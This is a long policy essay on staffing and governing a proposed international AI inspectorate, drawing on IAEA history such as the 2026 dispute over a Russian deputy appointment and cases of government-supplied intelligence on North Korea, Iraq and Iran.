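The IAEA's first Director General, Sterling Cole, was an American. After his single term, Cold War rivalry led members to look for someone from a neutral country, as Rauf recounts, and they chose Sigvard Eklund of Sweden. An AI inspectorate should require a neutral head from the start and exclude citizens of the United States and China. This would rule out many people who understand advanced AI, but the head can hire them. The head's main job is to run an international organization and withstand pressure from governments.

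Choosing a head from a neutral country is not enough to ensure neutrality. Amano's reported remark to the Americans did more to undermine his neutrality than his Japanese nationality did. The double majority is a better check, because governments in both camps can ask about a candidate's record before they vote. The nationality exclusion would still help developing states, which have waited longest for senior posts, and it would spare the two powers a fight over whose citizen holds the post first.

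A former AI executive would know where a company might hide a training run and which explanations to distrust, but might also own shares in an inspected company, have friends there or have spent years competing against it. Recusal works badly here because, if Belfield is right that the regime would deal with only five to ten large companies, a head who stepped back from every case involving a former employer could miss a large part of the work.

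A total ban on industry experience would go too far. Grossi and Amano were both representing their governments at the IAEA when they were chosen to lead it, and a former ambassador may have loyalties as strong as a former executive's. The treaty could require anyone from an AI company to have left at least five years before taking office and to have sold every financial interest in the industry by then. It should exclude founders and chief executives of companies subject to inspection altogether, because rival companies and their governments would not believe that they had become neutral.

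## Recruiting inspectors and senior staff

The head of an inspectorate signs its findings, but its staff take the measurements, write the first draft and decide which anomalies justify a second visit. A government that dislikes a report can ask where those staff come from, who used to employ them and who might hire them next. Such questions led to a public dispute at the IAEA in November 2026, when Grossi chose a Russian official under Ukrainian sanctions as one of his six deputies.

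### What the Statute requires

Article VII of the Statute makes the Director General responsible for appointing staff, under the Board's control. The "paramount consideration" in hiring is efficiency, technical competence and integrity. Subject to that, the IAEA must pay "due regard" to members' contributions and to recruiting from as wide an area of the world as possible. Nationality should therefore decide only between candidates of similar ability. The reference to contributions gives large contributors a claim to jobs, but the Statute doesn't specify how many.

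The same article forbids staff to seek or receive instructions from anyone outside the agency, and every member promises not to try to influence them. These rules don't remove career incentives. An inspector who expects to return to a ministry at home knows without being told which findings would please it.

The IAEA has long avoided national quotas. In 1995 it told its members that it had no "quotas" or "desirable ranges", although the Secretariat assessed the balance of nationalities for its own information. At that time the agency counted 702 posts as subject to geographical distribution, and 80 of them were vacant. Today it employs roughly 2,500 people from more than 100 countries.

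The agency's latest staffing report, which covers June 2023 to June 2025 and leaves out clerical and support staff, uses the UN statisticians' definition of a developing country, which includes China. Whether developing countries' share of the deputy posts has grown since 1981 depends on that definition. According to IAEA minutes, a Pakistani delegate complained that year that people from developing countries held one of five deputy posts and 5 of 22 director posts. In mid-2025 the six deputies came from Russia, the United States, China, France, Italy and Morocco, so the developing countries' share had risen to a third if China is included, but fallen to a sixth if it is not.

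An AI inspectorate should publish the nationality of its staff by department and grade, and list American and Chinese staff separately. A single figure for "developing countries" would hide the number of Chinese staff, the nationality the US government cares about most, and would make the agency's recruitment from other developing countries look better than it is.

### Short contracts and borrowed experts

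The IAEA's Statute requires it to keep its permanent staff to a minimum. Professional staff usually start on a three-year contract and, with some exceptions, leave after seven years. Rotation brings in people with recent technical experience and frees posts for other nationalities. It also means almost everyone has to think about their next job while still working at the IAEA.

If an employee expects to return to a government job, that government has a hold over them. Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet official working for the UN Secretariat, applied for asylum in the United States in 1983, months before his fixed-term contract ran out. His supervisors rated him highly and wanted to keep him, but the UN let the contract lapse, reasoning that the Soviet government had only lent him. The UN's staff tribunal upheld the decision, and in 1987 the International Court of Justice found no reason to overturn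 it. Other Soviet employees could see that they might lose their UN jobs if they displeased Moscow.

This kind of lending is called secondment, and the IAEA relies on a version of it. Governments supply and pay "cost-free experts", and the United States has sent them to the safeguards department since the late 1970s. They are useful because they arrive quickly with skills that the regular budget could not buy. But in 1999 the IAEA explained that temporary staff and staff paid with extrabudgetary money do not count towards geographical distribution, so a rich country can add its own people without changing the official balance of nationalities.

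The UN had a bigger dispute over the same practice. In the 1990s its peacekeeping department borrowed more than a hundred military officers, mostly from wealthy countries, which paid their salaries. Developing countries, which could not afford to lend anyone, objected that other countries were gaining posts this way. In 1997 the General Assembly told the Secretary-General to phase the officers out, and it restricted further loans to urgent or very specialized work.

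An AI inspectorate would be even more tempted than the IAEA to borrow staff from governments, because the national AI safety institutes already employ people who can test models. UNSCOM, the UN commission that inspected Iraq in the 1990s, also depended on staff lent by governments. If the founders cannot avoid secondment, they could at least have lending governments pay into a common pool, from which the inspectorate would pay the salaries, and let its head choose from several candidates for each post. The treaty could limit lent experts to 10% of professional staff, count them in the nationality figures and keep them off inspections of their own country and its main rival. It should end the practice after, say, five years unless members vote to renew it, because temporary secondments tend to become permanent.

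### One deputy and three accounts

Ferapontov's new post is head of the IAEA's Department of Nuclear Energy, which supports the use of nuclear power and has no safeguards inspectors. The post became vacant after the agency suspended Mikhail Chudakov, a Russian nuclear industry veteran, in September 2026. He had reportedly promoted one of his books to a UN youth group, and the book allegedly contained degrading remarks about feminism and LGBT people. The IAEA never commented publicly on the suspension, according to the Associated Press article *Ukraine criticizes IAEA plan to appoint sanctioned Russian official to senior post*.

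On 16 November Grossi sent the 35 governments on the Board a note proposing Alexey Ferapontov, deputy head of the Russian nuclear regulator Rostekhnadzor, as the new deputy for nuclear energy. He also proposed an American to run the management department, which Americans have led for decades, and a North Macedonian as a director in safeguards. He offered the governors an informal briefing but did not need a vote, because the Statute and staff regulations let the Director General make appointments.

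Ukraine protested the next day. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine protests IAEA Chief Grossi’s plan to appoint Russian official as deputy* (2026) quotes its foreign ministry as objecting to Ferapontov's part in bringing the occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant under Russian regulation, not to his citizenship. Ukraine had sanctioned him in February 2023, and he visited the plant in April 2024. Two Ukrainian ministries later argued that his appointment breached Article VII, which requires integrity as well as competence and protects staff from outside influence. They asked other members to have the decision reviewed, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *MFA, Energy Ministry express outrage over appointment of Russian official*.

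Sanctions by one side in a war do not prove that someone lacks integrity. Ukraine had a better argument, based on decisions by the IAEA's own members. The Board and the General Conference have repeatedly demanded that Russia return the plant to Ukrainian control, but Ferapontov's regulator has treated it as a Russian plant. A member could accept everything Grossi said about Ferapontov's expertise and still find this disqualifying.

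Grossi replied that he was appointing a person, not a country or a policy. In La Nación's *Polémica en plena carrera por la ONU* (2026), he calls Ferapontov a professional who happens to be Russian, and says it is a mistake to draw geopolitical conclusions. Kyiv Independent's *'Normal staffing issue'* reports that he later told the BBC this was "a normal staffing issue". He also said that international civil servants are independent and that nobody had protested when another Russian held the post.

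His last point is wrong, at least for the years since the invasion. In 2022 Greenpeace International, which opposes nuclear power, called for Chudakov's suspension because of his years at the state nuclear company Rosatom. Ukraine was trying that year to have Russians removed from key posts, according to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet. Espreso's *IAEA Director General Grossi responds to accusations against his Russian deputy* reports that Grossi had defended Chudakov in answer to a journalist.

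The claim about competence is harder to judge. Grossi praised Ferapontov as an expert in nuclear safety and security, which belong to a different department. Experience as a regulator still helps in advising countries on building reactors. But even if a Russian were the best candidate half the time, which is a generous assumption even for a leading exporter of reactors, the chance of selecting a Russian on merit five times in a row would be 1 in 32.

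Russia openly acknowledges the custom. According to the state broadcaster's news site Vesti, Russia's deputy representative in Vienna, Roman Ustinov, announced the appointment on 21 November and said that every head of the department since the IAEA's founding had been Soviet or Russian. But the Russian magazine Profile dates Russia's hold on the post only from 1982, and The Insider says it has lasted for almost all of the agency's 70 years. The UN General Assembly has declared many times that no post in the UN Secretariat belongs to one state, which shows that a written rule does not end such a custom.

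Much of what is known about the final decision comes from Russian officials. Grossi confirmed his plan on 18 November and defended the appointment as his own nine days later, but the news that the decision was final and that the contract still needed signing came from Ustinov. TASS reported that Ferapontov was expected in Vienna in early 2027. Three days after Ustinov spoke, an IAEA spokesperson had not yet answered the Kyiv Independent's questions, according to its article *Ukraine condemns decision to hand world nuclear body lead role*. UNN's *The head of the IAEA appointed a Russian as his deputy* (2026) cites Russian diplomats for the claim that some Western governments on the Board objected, although the EU did say publicly that it regretted the appointment. An agency that wants others to see its appointments as routine should announce them itself and give its reasons.

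No evidence shows that Grossi made the choice in order to win Russia's support for his UN candidacy. But the suspicion alone is damaging, because Ukraine depends on the IAEA's staff at Zaporizhzhia to report honestly.

### When a deputy cannot touch the main case

In June 2025, Chudakov told the state news agency RIA Novosti how the IAEA had handled such doubts. He said he had no part in Ukrainian matters or the Zaporizhzhia plant because he was a Russian citizen and Ukraine would be expected to protest. French and Italian deputies dealt with them instead. Colleagues also advised him not to visit certain countries or attend events in support of Russia.

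The arrangement probably protected the agency's work in Ukraine. In the same interview, however, Chudakov said that "we" go along with the Director General's requests about where to take part, and by "we" he seems to have meant Russia. This may have been loose talk at a conference in St Petersburg, but under Article VII the job should go to somebody who would not talk that way.

A department without inspectors can still matter in a dispute. Ukrainian military intelligence claimed in 2026 that Chudakov had obtained the agency's support for showing Crimea as Russian in its PRIS reactor database, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia demands using of russified place names for occupied Ukrainian territories* (2026). The claim comes from a party to the war and lacks independent confirmation, but the kind of influence it describes is plausible because whoever maintains a database chooses its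 labels.

The IAEA can keep staff away from sensitive files by nationality, but an AI inspectorate could not rely on this. A Russian deputy at the IAEA who is barred from Ukrainian matters still has most of the world's reactors to work on. If an AI inspectorate barred its American and Chinese deputies from cases about either country, they would have almost nothing left to do. The founders should keep both nationalities out of the small group that approves findings, and let them compete for posts in research, training or administration.

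To stop countries from keeping senior posts by custom, the treaty could add a separate rule that nobody may succeed a person of the same nationality in a senior post. This rule would have barred Ferapontov regardless of his record, which is unfair to him, but outsiders could easily check that it was followed. It would not have met Ukraine's objection, because Grossi could have given Ferapontov another department. To meet that objection, the treaty would also need to exclude anyone who, in the last five years, held a senior position in a government body or company whose conduct is in dispute before the inspectorate.

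A small panel from several regions is a better check on the choice of deputies than a board vote. The panel would interview candidates and publish a shortlist, and the head would choose from it and explain the choice in writing. Governments might prefer to have the board approve every deputy, which would catch a bad choice but would also let them trade posts, as they trade votes for the head.

### What a quota would do

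A national quota looks like a cure for customary posts, because it gives every country a known share. The UN Secretariat calculates one for each member. It begins with a set number of posts, the "base figure", and reserves a part of it for members in proportion to their dues, which the UN Joint Inspection Unit (1996) calls the "contribution factor". Since 1988 dues have carried a weight of 55%, equal membership 40% and population 5%:

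posts = base figure × (0.40 ÷ number of members + 0.55 × share of dues + 0.05 × share of population)

In an inspectorate with 193 members and 100 posts, the United States, which pays 22% of the dues and has about 4% of the world's people, would get 12.5 posts. China, which pays 20% of the dues and has about 17% of the people, would get 12.1. Together, the two countries would have a claim to about 25 posts, almost entirely because of their dues.

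| How the 100 posts are divided | United States | China | Other 191 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN weights, dues of 22% and 20% | 12.5 | 12.1 | 75.4 |
| UN weights, dues of 15% each | 8.7 | 9.3 | 82.0 |
| Equal share for every member | 0.5 | 0.5 | 99.0 |

The cap on dues would make the budget safer and free about seven posts for other countries. A small, poor state would still be entitled to about a fifth of a post, almost entirely because it is a member. The UN reduces this problem by giving each country a range of posts with a minimum width, so that a small state can have several nationals on the staff without exceeding its share.

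A review by the UN Secretary-General explains that most staff now count toward their country's target only while they occupy a post in the geographical system. A country can therefore be below its target even when many of its citizens work for the organization.

Governments also come to treat a target as an entitlement. A government below its number has a grievance, and a manager with a vacancy has to consider candidates' nationality before their skills. The formula does not cover which jobs go to which nationals, so twelve Chinese translators and twelve American data analysts would satisfy it.

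A ceiling on each nationality's share of posts would do less harm than a target. If no nationality could fill more than 10% of the posts in any department, the United States and China could not dominate the inspection teams, but neither could demand ten posts. Developing countries would no longer be promised a set number of posts, but they would gain more from a ceiling than from a target of a fifth of a post each, provided they had enough qualified candidates to fill the posts this opened up.

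### Whether nationality changes what people do

There is little direct evidence on whether inspectors favour their own states, because inspectorates do not publish who wrote which finding. Research on other international officials gives some reason for concern. *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (2005), by Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo, found strong evidence in judges' votes that they favour the states that appoint them and states about as wealthy as their own. It found weak or no evidence that the votes followed military alliances.

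The nationality of senior officials can also affect where money goes. In *Towards the Greater Good?* (2018), Kai Gehring and Stephan Schneider studied the European Union's agriculture commissioners, who must not take instructions from their home governments. When a country's national held the post, that country's share of the EU budget rose by about one percentage point, or €850 million a year.

Judges and commissioners have more discretion than an inspector weighing a sample. The findings about them apply better to the choices around a measurement, such as which site to visit or whether an explanation is good enough. Testing an AI model involves many more of these choices, so the founders of an AI inspectorate should worry more about staff nationality than the IAEA's founders did.

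Open competition will not correct the imbalance by itself. Paul Novosad and Eric Werker studied 60 years of senior UN appointments in *Who Runs the International System?* (2019) and found that small, rich democracies such as the Nordic countries were the most over-represented. Countries that invested in diplomacy were also better represented. An AI inspectorate that simply advertised its posts would probably recruit from the same countries, plus the United States.

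### Shares, salaries and the next job

Most model testers work for a few companies in two countries, and an inspectorate would have trouble hiring them away. UN salaries are based on those of the best-paid national civil service, and AI companies pay far more than any government. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which is about what the OPCW spends in a year. Meta disputed his account.

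The inspectorate could pay a few specialists more than the UN scale allows. Thirty people at €500,000 each would cost €15 million, or 15% of a €100 million budget, though a leading laboratory might offer each of them much more. The money would do more good if the inspectorate hired these specialists only for model tests, since hardware checks need skills that are easier to find.

Recruits from the industry are likely to own shares in it. An evaluator with $2 million in a developer's stock would lose $100,000 if a bad report cut the share price by 5%. The treaty should therefore require inspectors to sell any holdings in AI developers, cloud companies and chipmakers before they start. Several leading developers have been private companies whose staff need permission to sell, so a company could keep an expert out of the inspectorate by delaying its consent. To prevent this, each government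 would have to require its companies to buy back the shares at a recent price within 90 days.

Staff need a lighter rule on past employment than the head does. If a specialist has worked for one of eight inspected companies, a colleague can take that company's cases while the specialist works on the other seven. A three-year recusal would outlast most of the specialist's knowledge of current projects and most friendships on the old team. Former employees also have legal duties of secrecy, and the treaty should release them from these when they talk to the inspectorate about safety. Some staff will have obligations to their governments too. China's 2017 intelligence law requires Chinese citizens to assist the state's intelligence work, and an American who once held a security clearance has lifelong duties to the US government. The inspectorate cannot cancel these obligations, but it can limit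 each person's access to a rival's secrets to what the task requires.

The hope of a future job may be the hardest influence to remove. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. Examiners were also lenient toward other firms that might have hired them. The effect was strongest in years when the firms were hiring.

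The prospect of a private job can also make officials stricter. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan and colleagues followed 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Their results were mostly consistent with the idea that lawyers who want private work enforce the law harder to show their skill. But law firms want lawyers with a reputation for winning cases, whereas an AI company would be hiring someone who had just judged its own product, so the patent examiners are the closer comparison.

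A waiting period before inspectors can join an inspected company would weaken their incentive to favour a future employer. With 100 specialists on seven-year contracts, about 14 would leave each year. Paying each of them a €150,000 salary during a one-year wait would cost €2.1 million a year, or about 2% of the budget. A two-year ban would be safer, but the field changes so fast that two years away could end a technical career, and good candidates would refuse the job. One year is a reasonable start for inspectors, but those who led a test of a company's model should wait two years before joining that company.

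### Putting the teams together

Teams of mixed nationality are the easiest way to guard against national bias. A team might have one member from a country aligned with the United States, one from a country aligned with China, and a leader from neither group. All three would sign the measurements, and any who disagreed with the interpretation would write a dissent. The inspected state's engineers would know that someone from a friendly country had seen the same readings as the rest of the team.

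Either side could still use its member of such a team to learn how the other builds its data centres, so the inspected state will want a say in who comes. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the IAEA proposes inspectors by name and nationality, and the state may refuse them. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several of the most experienced inspectors working there, reportedly French and German nationals, after their governments had criticized Iran. Grossi protested, but Iran's agreement gave it the right to do this.

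An AI treaty could let each state refuse one inspector in ten without explanation. If there were 80 inspectors, a state could refuse eight, enough to exclude suspected spies but too few to exclude a whole alliance. The inspectorate would replace a refused inspector with someone from the same group, so refusals could not change the team's balance.

Teams like these need recruits from countries without a frontier laboratory, and a training school is the most direct way to find them. The IAEA has trained young graduates from developing countries in safeguards since the 1980s. A school for AI inspectors could take 40 people a year at perhaps €60,000 each, or €2.4 million a year. If a third of them joined the inspectorate and stayed for seven years, they would eventually fill more than 90 posts. The rest would leave for industry or go home as regulators, where they would still be useful to their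 countries.

A school would take time to train inspectors, and its first teachers would come from the same companies and countries as the rest of the field. The first classes should therefore learn hardware inspection, which depends less on what the laboratories know. For its first few years, the inspectorate would also have to recruit openly and borrow a limited number of experts. The United States and China would accept this more readily if the school admitted students from their allies and partners as well. Developing countries should insist that the school add model testing within a fixed time, because otherwise their nationals would inspect only hardware while Americans and Chinese tested the models.

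### Outside evaluators in the laboratories

Two American companies have offered a small trial of independent staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for third-party evaluators to work inside AI companies, and Anthropic unilaterally committed to this. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

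An embedded evaluator can see failed tests, internal warnings and unreleased models, whereas a visitor sees what the company has prepared. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants, and normally moves them after seven years so that they do not grow too close to the operator. The inspectors may not own shares in the companies they oversee. Most importantly, the commission employs them, and the plant cannot send them away.

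The AI pledges are voluntary, so their value depends on terms that a company could set for itself. If the company chooses the evaluators, pays them and can end their access, they are consultants, however honest. They become more like inspectors if another body selects and pays them, they are allowed to report a danger to a public authority without the company's consent, and the company must publish its reasons for removing one. Protecting commercial secrets can justify cutting lines from a report, but it should not justify withholding the conclusion.

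Even with all these protections, evaluators would not persuade Beijing if they were all American, because it would see only one group of Americans approving the work of another. The companies could improve on this at little risk by letting a few evaluators from neutral countries join tests of models they have already released. If a Chinese developer accepted evaluators from the same group, an inspectorate would have its first candidates with experience in both countries.

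## Handling information supplied by governments

A state that hides a data centre will leave it off the list it gives the inspectors, who could count chips at the declared sites for years without learning of it. Even a well-staffed inspectorate therefore needs someone outside to tell it where to look. Governments have the best means of finding hidden sites, including spy satellites, intercepted messages and paid informants, and they use most of these against their rivals.

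The IAEA has needed outside information in its hardest cases. It missed Iraq's weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and Time's *Bomb Brigades* presents its later firmness towards North Korea as an attempt to avoid a similar embarrassment. The first clues about Iran's enrichment programme came from outside the agency. ElBaradei (2003), in *Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors*, said he had gone to Iran to discuss information that reached the agency the previous September. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, credits Iranian whistleblowers with providing the clues. An exiled opposition group had publicly named the sites in August 2002, and analysts have long suspected that a foreign intelligence service briefed it. An inspectorate may therefore know who delivered a piece of information without knowing where it originated.

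### The pictures of Yongbyon

North Korea first declared its nuclear material to the IAEA in May 1992 and let inspectors take samples at its Yongbyon complex. According to IAEA (1993), Hans Blix, then Director General, told the UN Security Council that the plutonium and the waste were like two gloves that did not match. The isotopes in the waste pointed to plutonium that North Korea had not declared, and there also seemed to be waste from the declared plutonium that inspectors had not seen. North Korea said it had separated plutonium at Yongbyon's unfinished reprocessing plant only once, in 1990, but the analysis suggested several occasions. The samples could not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

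Inspectors now wanted to find the other waste, and a third party told the agency about possible storage sites. In September 1992 two officials visited a building that their hosts said had one storey. They saw some military equipment and nothing nuclear. Satellite pictures taken during construction showed a lower storey, later hidden by landscaping, that looked built to hold nuclear waste. Pictures from that autumn showed workers covering another waste site with earth, erasing its road and planting trees. The officials also visited another place and decided it had nothing to do with nuclear work, so the agency stopped investigating it.

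The Board saw the pictures in a closed session in February 1993. A former inspector recalls in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a training transcript from the US national laboratory PNNL, that intelligence agencies controlled such images at the time and that the Board had never had a presentation like it. The governors asked North Korea, without a vote, to open both sites. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the NPT. In April the Board found it in non-compliance.

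Pak (1995) circulated the account of North Korea's atomic energy department in *Letter dated 21 March 1995 from the Permanent Representative*. The department said that the photographs were forgeries from "a third State" and that the IAEA had joined a big power in espionage. It also said that developing states on the Board had voted down the use of such material in 1991 and 1992. The Board did debate the question, but in February 1992 it reaffirmed the agency's right to obtain additional information and visit additional places.

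None of this refuted the evidence from the samples, which inspectors had taken with North Korea's permission. North Korea attributed the results to an error in the agency's calculations and said that its scientists had poured a solution from a 1975 experiment into the waste tank. Inspectors could have tested these claims by sampling the two sites, but North Korea would not let them.

The IAEA's case was sound because it had found a discrepancy itself before it used anyone else's pictures. An AI inspectorate should follow the same order. Otherwise, a rival state could invent a tip about a secret military computing centre, knowing that the accused state would refuse a visit, and then cite the refusal as proof. Refusing to admit inspectors should count against a state only if the inspectorate has already gathered its own evidence.

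### Forged papers from Niger

Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the American and British governments said that Iraq had sought uranium abroad. The IAEA asked for the evidence, and in February 2003 the United States gave it documents about a supposed purchase from Niger, which it had received from another government. The CIA's declassified note *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003) records that American officials expressed concern about the documents' veracity when they passed them on.

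The IAEA compared the documents' format, contents and signatures with genuine correspondence from Niger's government, according to VOA, and asked both countries about the allegation. One letter carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office more than ten years earlier. Iraq suggested that an official's visit to Niger in 1999 might have prompted the allegation. On 7 March ElBaradei told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic, and independent experts agreed (Warrick, 2003, *Some Evidence on Iraq Called Fake*). The CIA's analysts wrote on 11 March that they did not dispute this conclusion, and the invasion began on 20 March.

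The IAEA needed only weeks to expose the documents describing a uranium sale from Niger to Iraq as forgeries once it had them. But American officials had held copies since October 2002, and President George W. Bush had repeated the uranium claim in his State of the Union speech in January 2003. An AI inspectorate should give an accusation no weight until it has the underlying document and the supplying government's written doubts about it. If a government makes an accusation publicly, the treaty could require it to hand over its evidence within two weeks.

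ElBaradei said that "a number of states" had supplied the documents, but those states had all passed on the same forgeries. Britain said it had separate intelligence, and a British review accepted this in 2004, but an inspector who only counted the accusing governments would have been badly misled.

### Evidence that Iran could not examine

From 2005 the United States showed the IAEA documents, reportedly from a laptop smuggled out of Iran, that described work on uranium conversion, high explosives and a missile warhead. Iran called them fabrications. In 2008 the agency told its members that it could not give Iran some of the documents because the suppliers had let its staff see them but not keep copies. Iran then complained that it could not answer evidence it had no chance to examine, which was a fair objection even though it also suited Iran.

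The case against Iran grew stronger as the agency obtained other sources. In 2011 it reported that more than ten governments had supplied information, and it judged the evidence as a whole, including its own findings, credible. In 2015 it concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003. Some work continued afterwards, but none of it went beyond studies and acquiring certain skills. Iran still insists that its programme has always been peaceful (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*).

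In 2018 Israel supplied a large archive that its agents had stolen from Tehran. It also publicly named a warehouse in the city's Turquzabad district, where inspectors took samples early the next year and found particles of processed uranium. Iran could easily dismiss papers stolen by an enemy, but it could not convincingly explain the particles.

The founders of an AI inspectorate should bar it from citing a government's document in a finding unless that government lets it keep a copy and tell the accused state what the document contains. The inspectorate can still use material that doesn't meet these conditions to decide where to look.

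### Russia's objection

From 2012 to 2014 Russia challenged the IAEA's practice of evaluating each state as a whole, using everything the agency knows about it. Russian diplomats feared that inspectors would choose which countries to examine more closely based on secret tips from Western governments, and several developing states shared the concern. In 2013 and 2014 the Secretariat published explanations of its method. It promised to check the quality of outside information and to base any differences in treatment on objective factors, such as which nuclear facilities a state has. The Board took note of the longer explanation in September 2014, and the argument died down without a clear settlement.

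Russia was hardly a neutral critic, since it was defending Iran at the time and inspectors see only the Russian facilities that it volunteers. If the agency had ignored all information from governments, it would have gone back to the system that missed Iraq's programme. But Russia did have a point about procedure. IAEA members were still arguing over how the agency treated such material two decades after it showed them the pictures of Yongbyon. An AI treaty should set out in an annex how the inspectorate will handle information from governments, before anyone submits a tip, and the same method should apply to every state.

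### How far a rival's report should move the inspectors

A tip from a government can justify more investigation but not a verdict. Suppose inspectors think there is a 5% chance that a country has a hidden data centre, and a rival government then reports that it has one. The rival would have an 80% chance of making this report if the centre exists, and a 30% chance if it doesn't, because the rival makes mistakes and sometimes has reasons to accuse. Given these figures, the report raises the probability that the centre exists from 5% to about 12%.

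Imagine 1,000 countries in this position. Fifty have a hidden centre, and the rival reports 40 of them. The other 950 have none, and it reports 285 of those too. Only 40 of the 325 accused countries are guilty, or about 12%. The general formula uses odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if true ÷ chance of the evidence if false)

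The old odds are 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.053. The report multiplies them by 0.80 ÷ 0.30, or about 2.7, which gives new odds of 0.14, again a 12% chance.

Suppose inspectors then find independent evidence, such as unexplained heat from a large building, that is 14 times more likely if the centre exists than if it doesn't. The odds that it exists rise to 1.96 to 1, a probability of 66%. That is a good reason to demand a visit, but about one in three accusations based on such evidence would still be false.

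A second government then sends a report copied from the first government's. The copy adds no evidence, because it would arrive whether or not the first report was true. The table shows what happens if inspectors don't notice the copying.

| What inspectors have | Chance of a hidden data centre |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 5% |
| One report from a rival | 12% |
| The same report and a copy, counted correctly | 12% |
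| The same report and a copy, counted as two sources | 27% |
| The same report and two copies, counted as three sources | 50% |
| One report and independent evidence | 66% |

If three allies repeat the same rumour, an unlikely accusation could seem as likely to be true as false. The tip is still useful, because the independent evidence alone would raise the probability that the accusation is true to only 42%.

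A fair test can also produce evidence in favour of the accused. Suppose inspectors would find the heat 70% of the time if the centre existed and 5% of the time if it did not, again a ratio of 14. If they find no heat, the chance that the centre exists falls from 12% to about 4%, slightly below where it started.

The percentages are guesses, and nobody could calculate them precisely for a real accusation. An inspectorate could learn something about them by recording how often each supplier's tips proved right. It would also have to guard against bias in its own analysts, who may see suspicious heat in an ambiguous picture because they already know about the tip, in which case their reading is no longer independent evidence.

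### How American intelligence used UNSCOM

Inspectors enter buildings that few foreign spies can reach, so governments also want the information inspectors collect. UNSCOM, which searched Iraq for banned weapons from 1991, relied on governments for staff and equipment. In the mid-1990s it began to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces to find out how Iraq was hiding its weapons work. In 1998 the United States took over much of the eavesdropping and gave UNSCOM only part of the results.

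Press reports in early 1999, which American officials partly confirmed, described a second operation. American agents had worked among the technicians who maintained UNSCOM's monitoring cameras and hidden listening equipment in the system without the commission's knowledge.

Iraq had called the inspectors spies for years, and these reports showed that it was partly right. In December 1998 American and British aircraft had bombed Iraq for four days, hitting sites belonging to the forces that protected Saddam Hussein. It is not publicly known how much the eavesdropping helped to choose the targets. UNSCOM never returned to Iraq, which then went four years without inspections. In 2003 Blix reported on the first three months of new inspections in *Weapons Inspectors' Briefing on Iraq, UN Security Council, March 7*.

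UNSCOM relied on seconded staff, but its successor, UNMOVIC, headed by Blix, used inspectors whom the UN employed and paid from Iraqi oil revenue. Blix accepted tips from governments through one officer, but he insisted that UNMOVIC give them no intelligence in return.

Some American analysts worried that these rules would weaken inspections. Blix later said tips had led to finds at only three of the sites UNMOVIC visited, and to weapons of mass destruction at none. American inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion either, so the rules had not caused UNMOVIC to miss any. It is harder to tell from Iraq whether a one-way flow of information would discourage suppliers from sharing good leads, because they had few to share.

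### Iran's refusal in 2026

Similar fears are central to Iran's current dispute with the IAEA. Inspectors have not returned to the nuclear sites that the United States and Israel bombed in June 2025. According to Liechtenstein, Iran's stock before the attacks included 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Under its guidelines, the IAEA should check such material every month, but it has been unable to do so since the bombing.

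Iran argues that inspections would help its attackers. AFP's *Iran rules out UN inspections of damaged nuclear sites until war ends* reports that Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi said in November that the request to visit the damaged sites was probably meant to assess how well American weapons had worked. In Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*, ambassador Reza Najafi accuses the IAEA of blaming the victim for a loss of information that the bombing caused. Iran's mission in Vienna told the Board that the agency's information might help safeguards but would certainly help further attacks, according to Mehr's Arabic service.

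The United States made the dispute worse on 6 November by advertising up to $20 million, and possible relocation, for information about Iran's nuclear facilities, equipment and personnel. Fakti's *US Offers $20 Million for Information on Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2026) attributes the offer to a State Department programme, while AFP's *Iran slams US's 'repugnant' $20mn reward for nuclear info* (2026) attributes it to the US military. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi asked the IAEA's head and the Security Council to condemn the offer. In a letter to the agency, Iran also asked that information about its programme not be "disclosed, misused or exploited".

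On 18 November, Iran, Russia and China said that full inspections could resume only after the attacks and threats ended and Iran received credible guarantees. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied the next day. They accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical reason prevented inspectors from returning (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). They also argued that no state can suspend its safeguards agreement on its own (Israel National News, *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*).

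The four powers have the better legal argument. If threats from an enemy released a state from inspection, many states could claim the exemption, including some with a bomb to hide. Iran may want to keep its uranium out of sight for that reason. There is also no public evidence that the IAEA has given anyone information for an attack.

But the four powers did not answer Iran's practical worry. The United States, one of the governments that bombed Iran, sits on the Board and receives the agency's reports, so it could learn a site's location without a leak. Inspectors were due to visit Iran's newest enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing began, and the IAEA still does not know exactly where it is. If inspectors found it now and reported the location to the Board, the United States would have it at once. Trump said in November that the United States might have to attack another suspected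 underground site, Pickaxe Mountain. The agency's confidentiality is also weak, since the Associated Press saw its confidential November report on the day members received it.

Data centres could become targets for bombs and hackers too. An AI treaty should forbid members to attack inspected sites by either means, or to use information from inspections to do so. India and Pakistan signed a pact in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of them every January. Such a ban could not stop a determined attacker, but it would let the inspectorate condemn an attack without appearing to take sides.

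The treaty should also specify how inspections resume after an attack. The first inspectors to return could come from countries outside the conflict and be limited to counting and sealing equipment, and the report to members could give totals without locations. Iran might still have refused such an offer, but its refusal would have been harder to explain.

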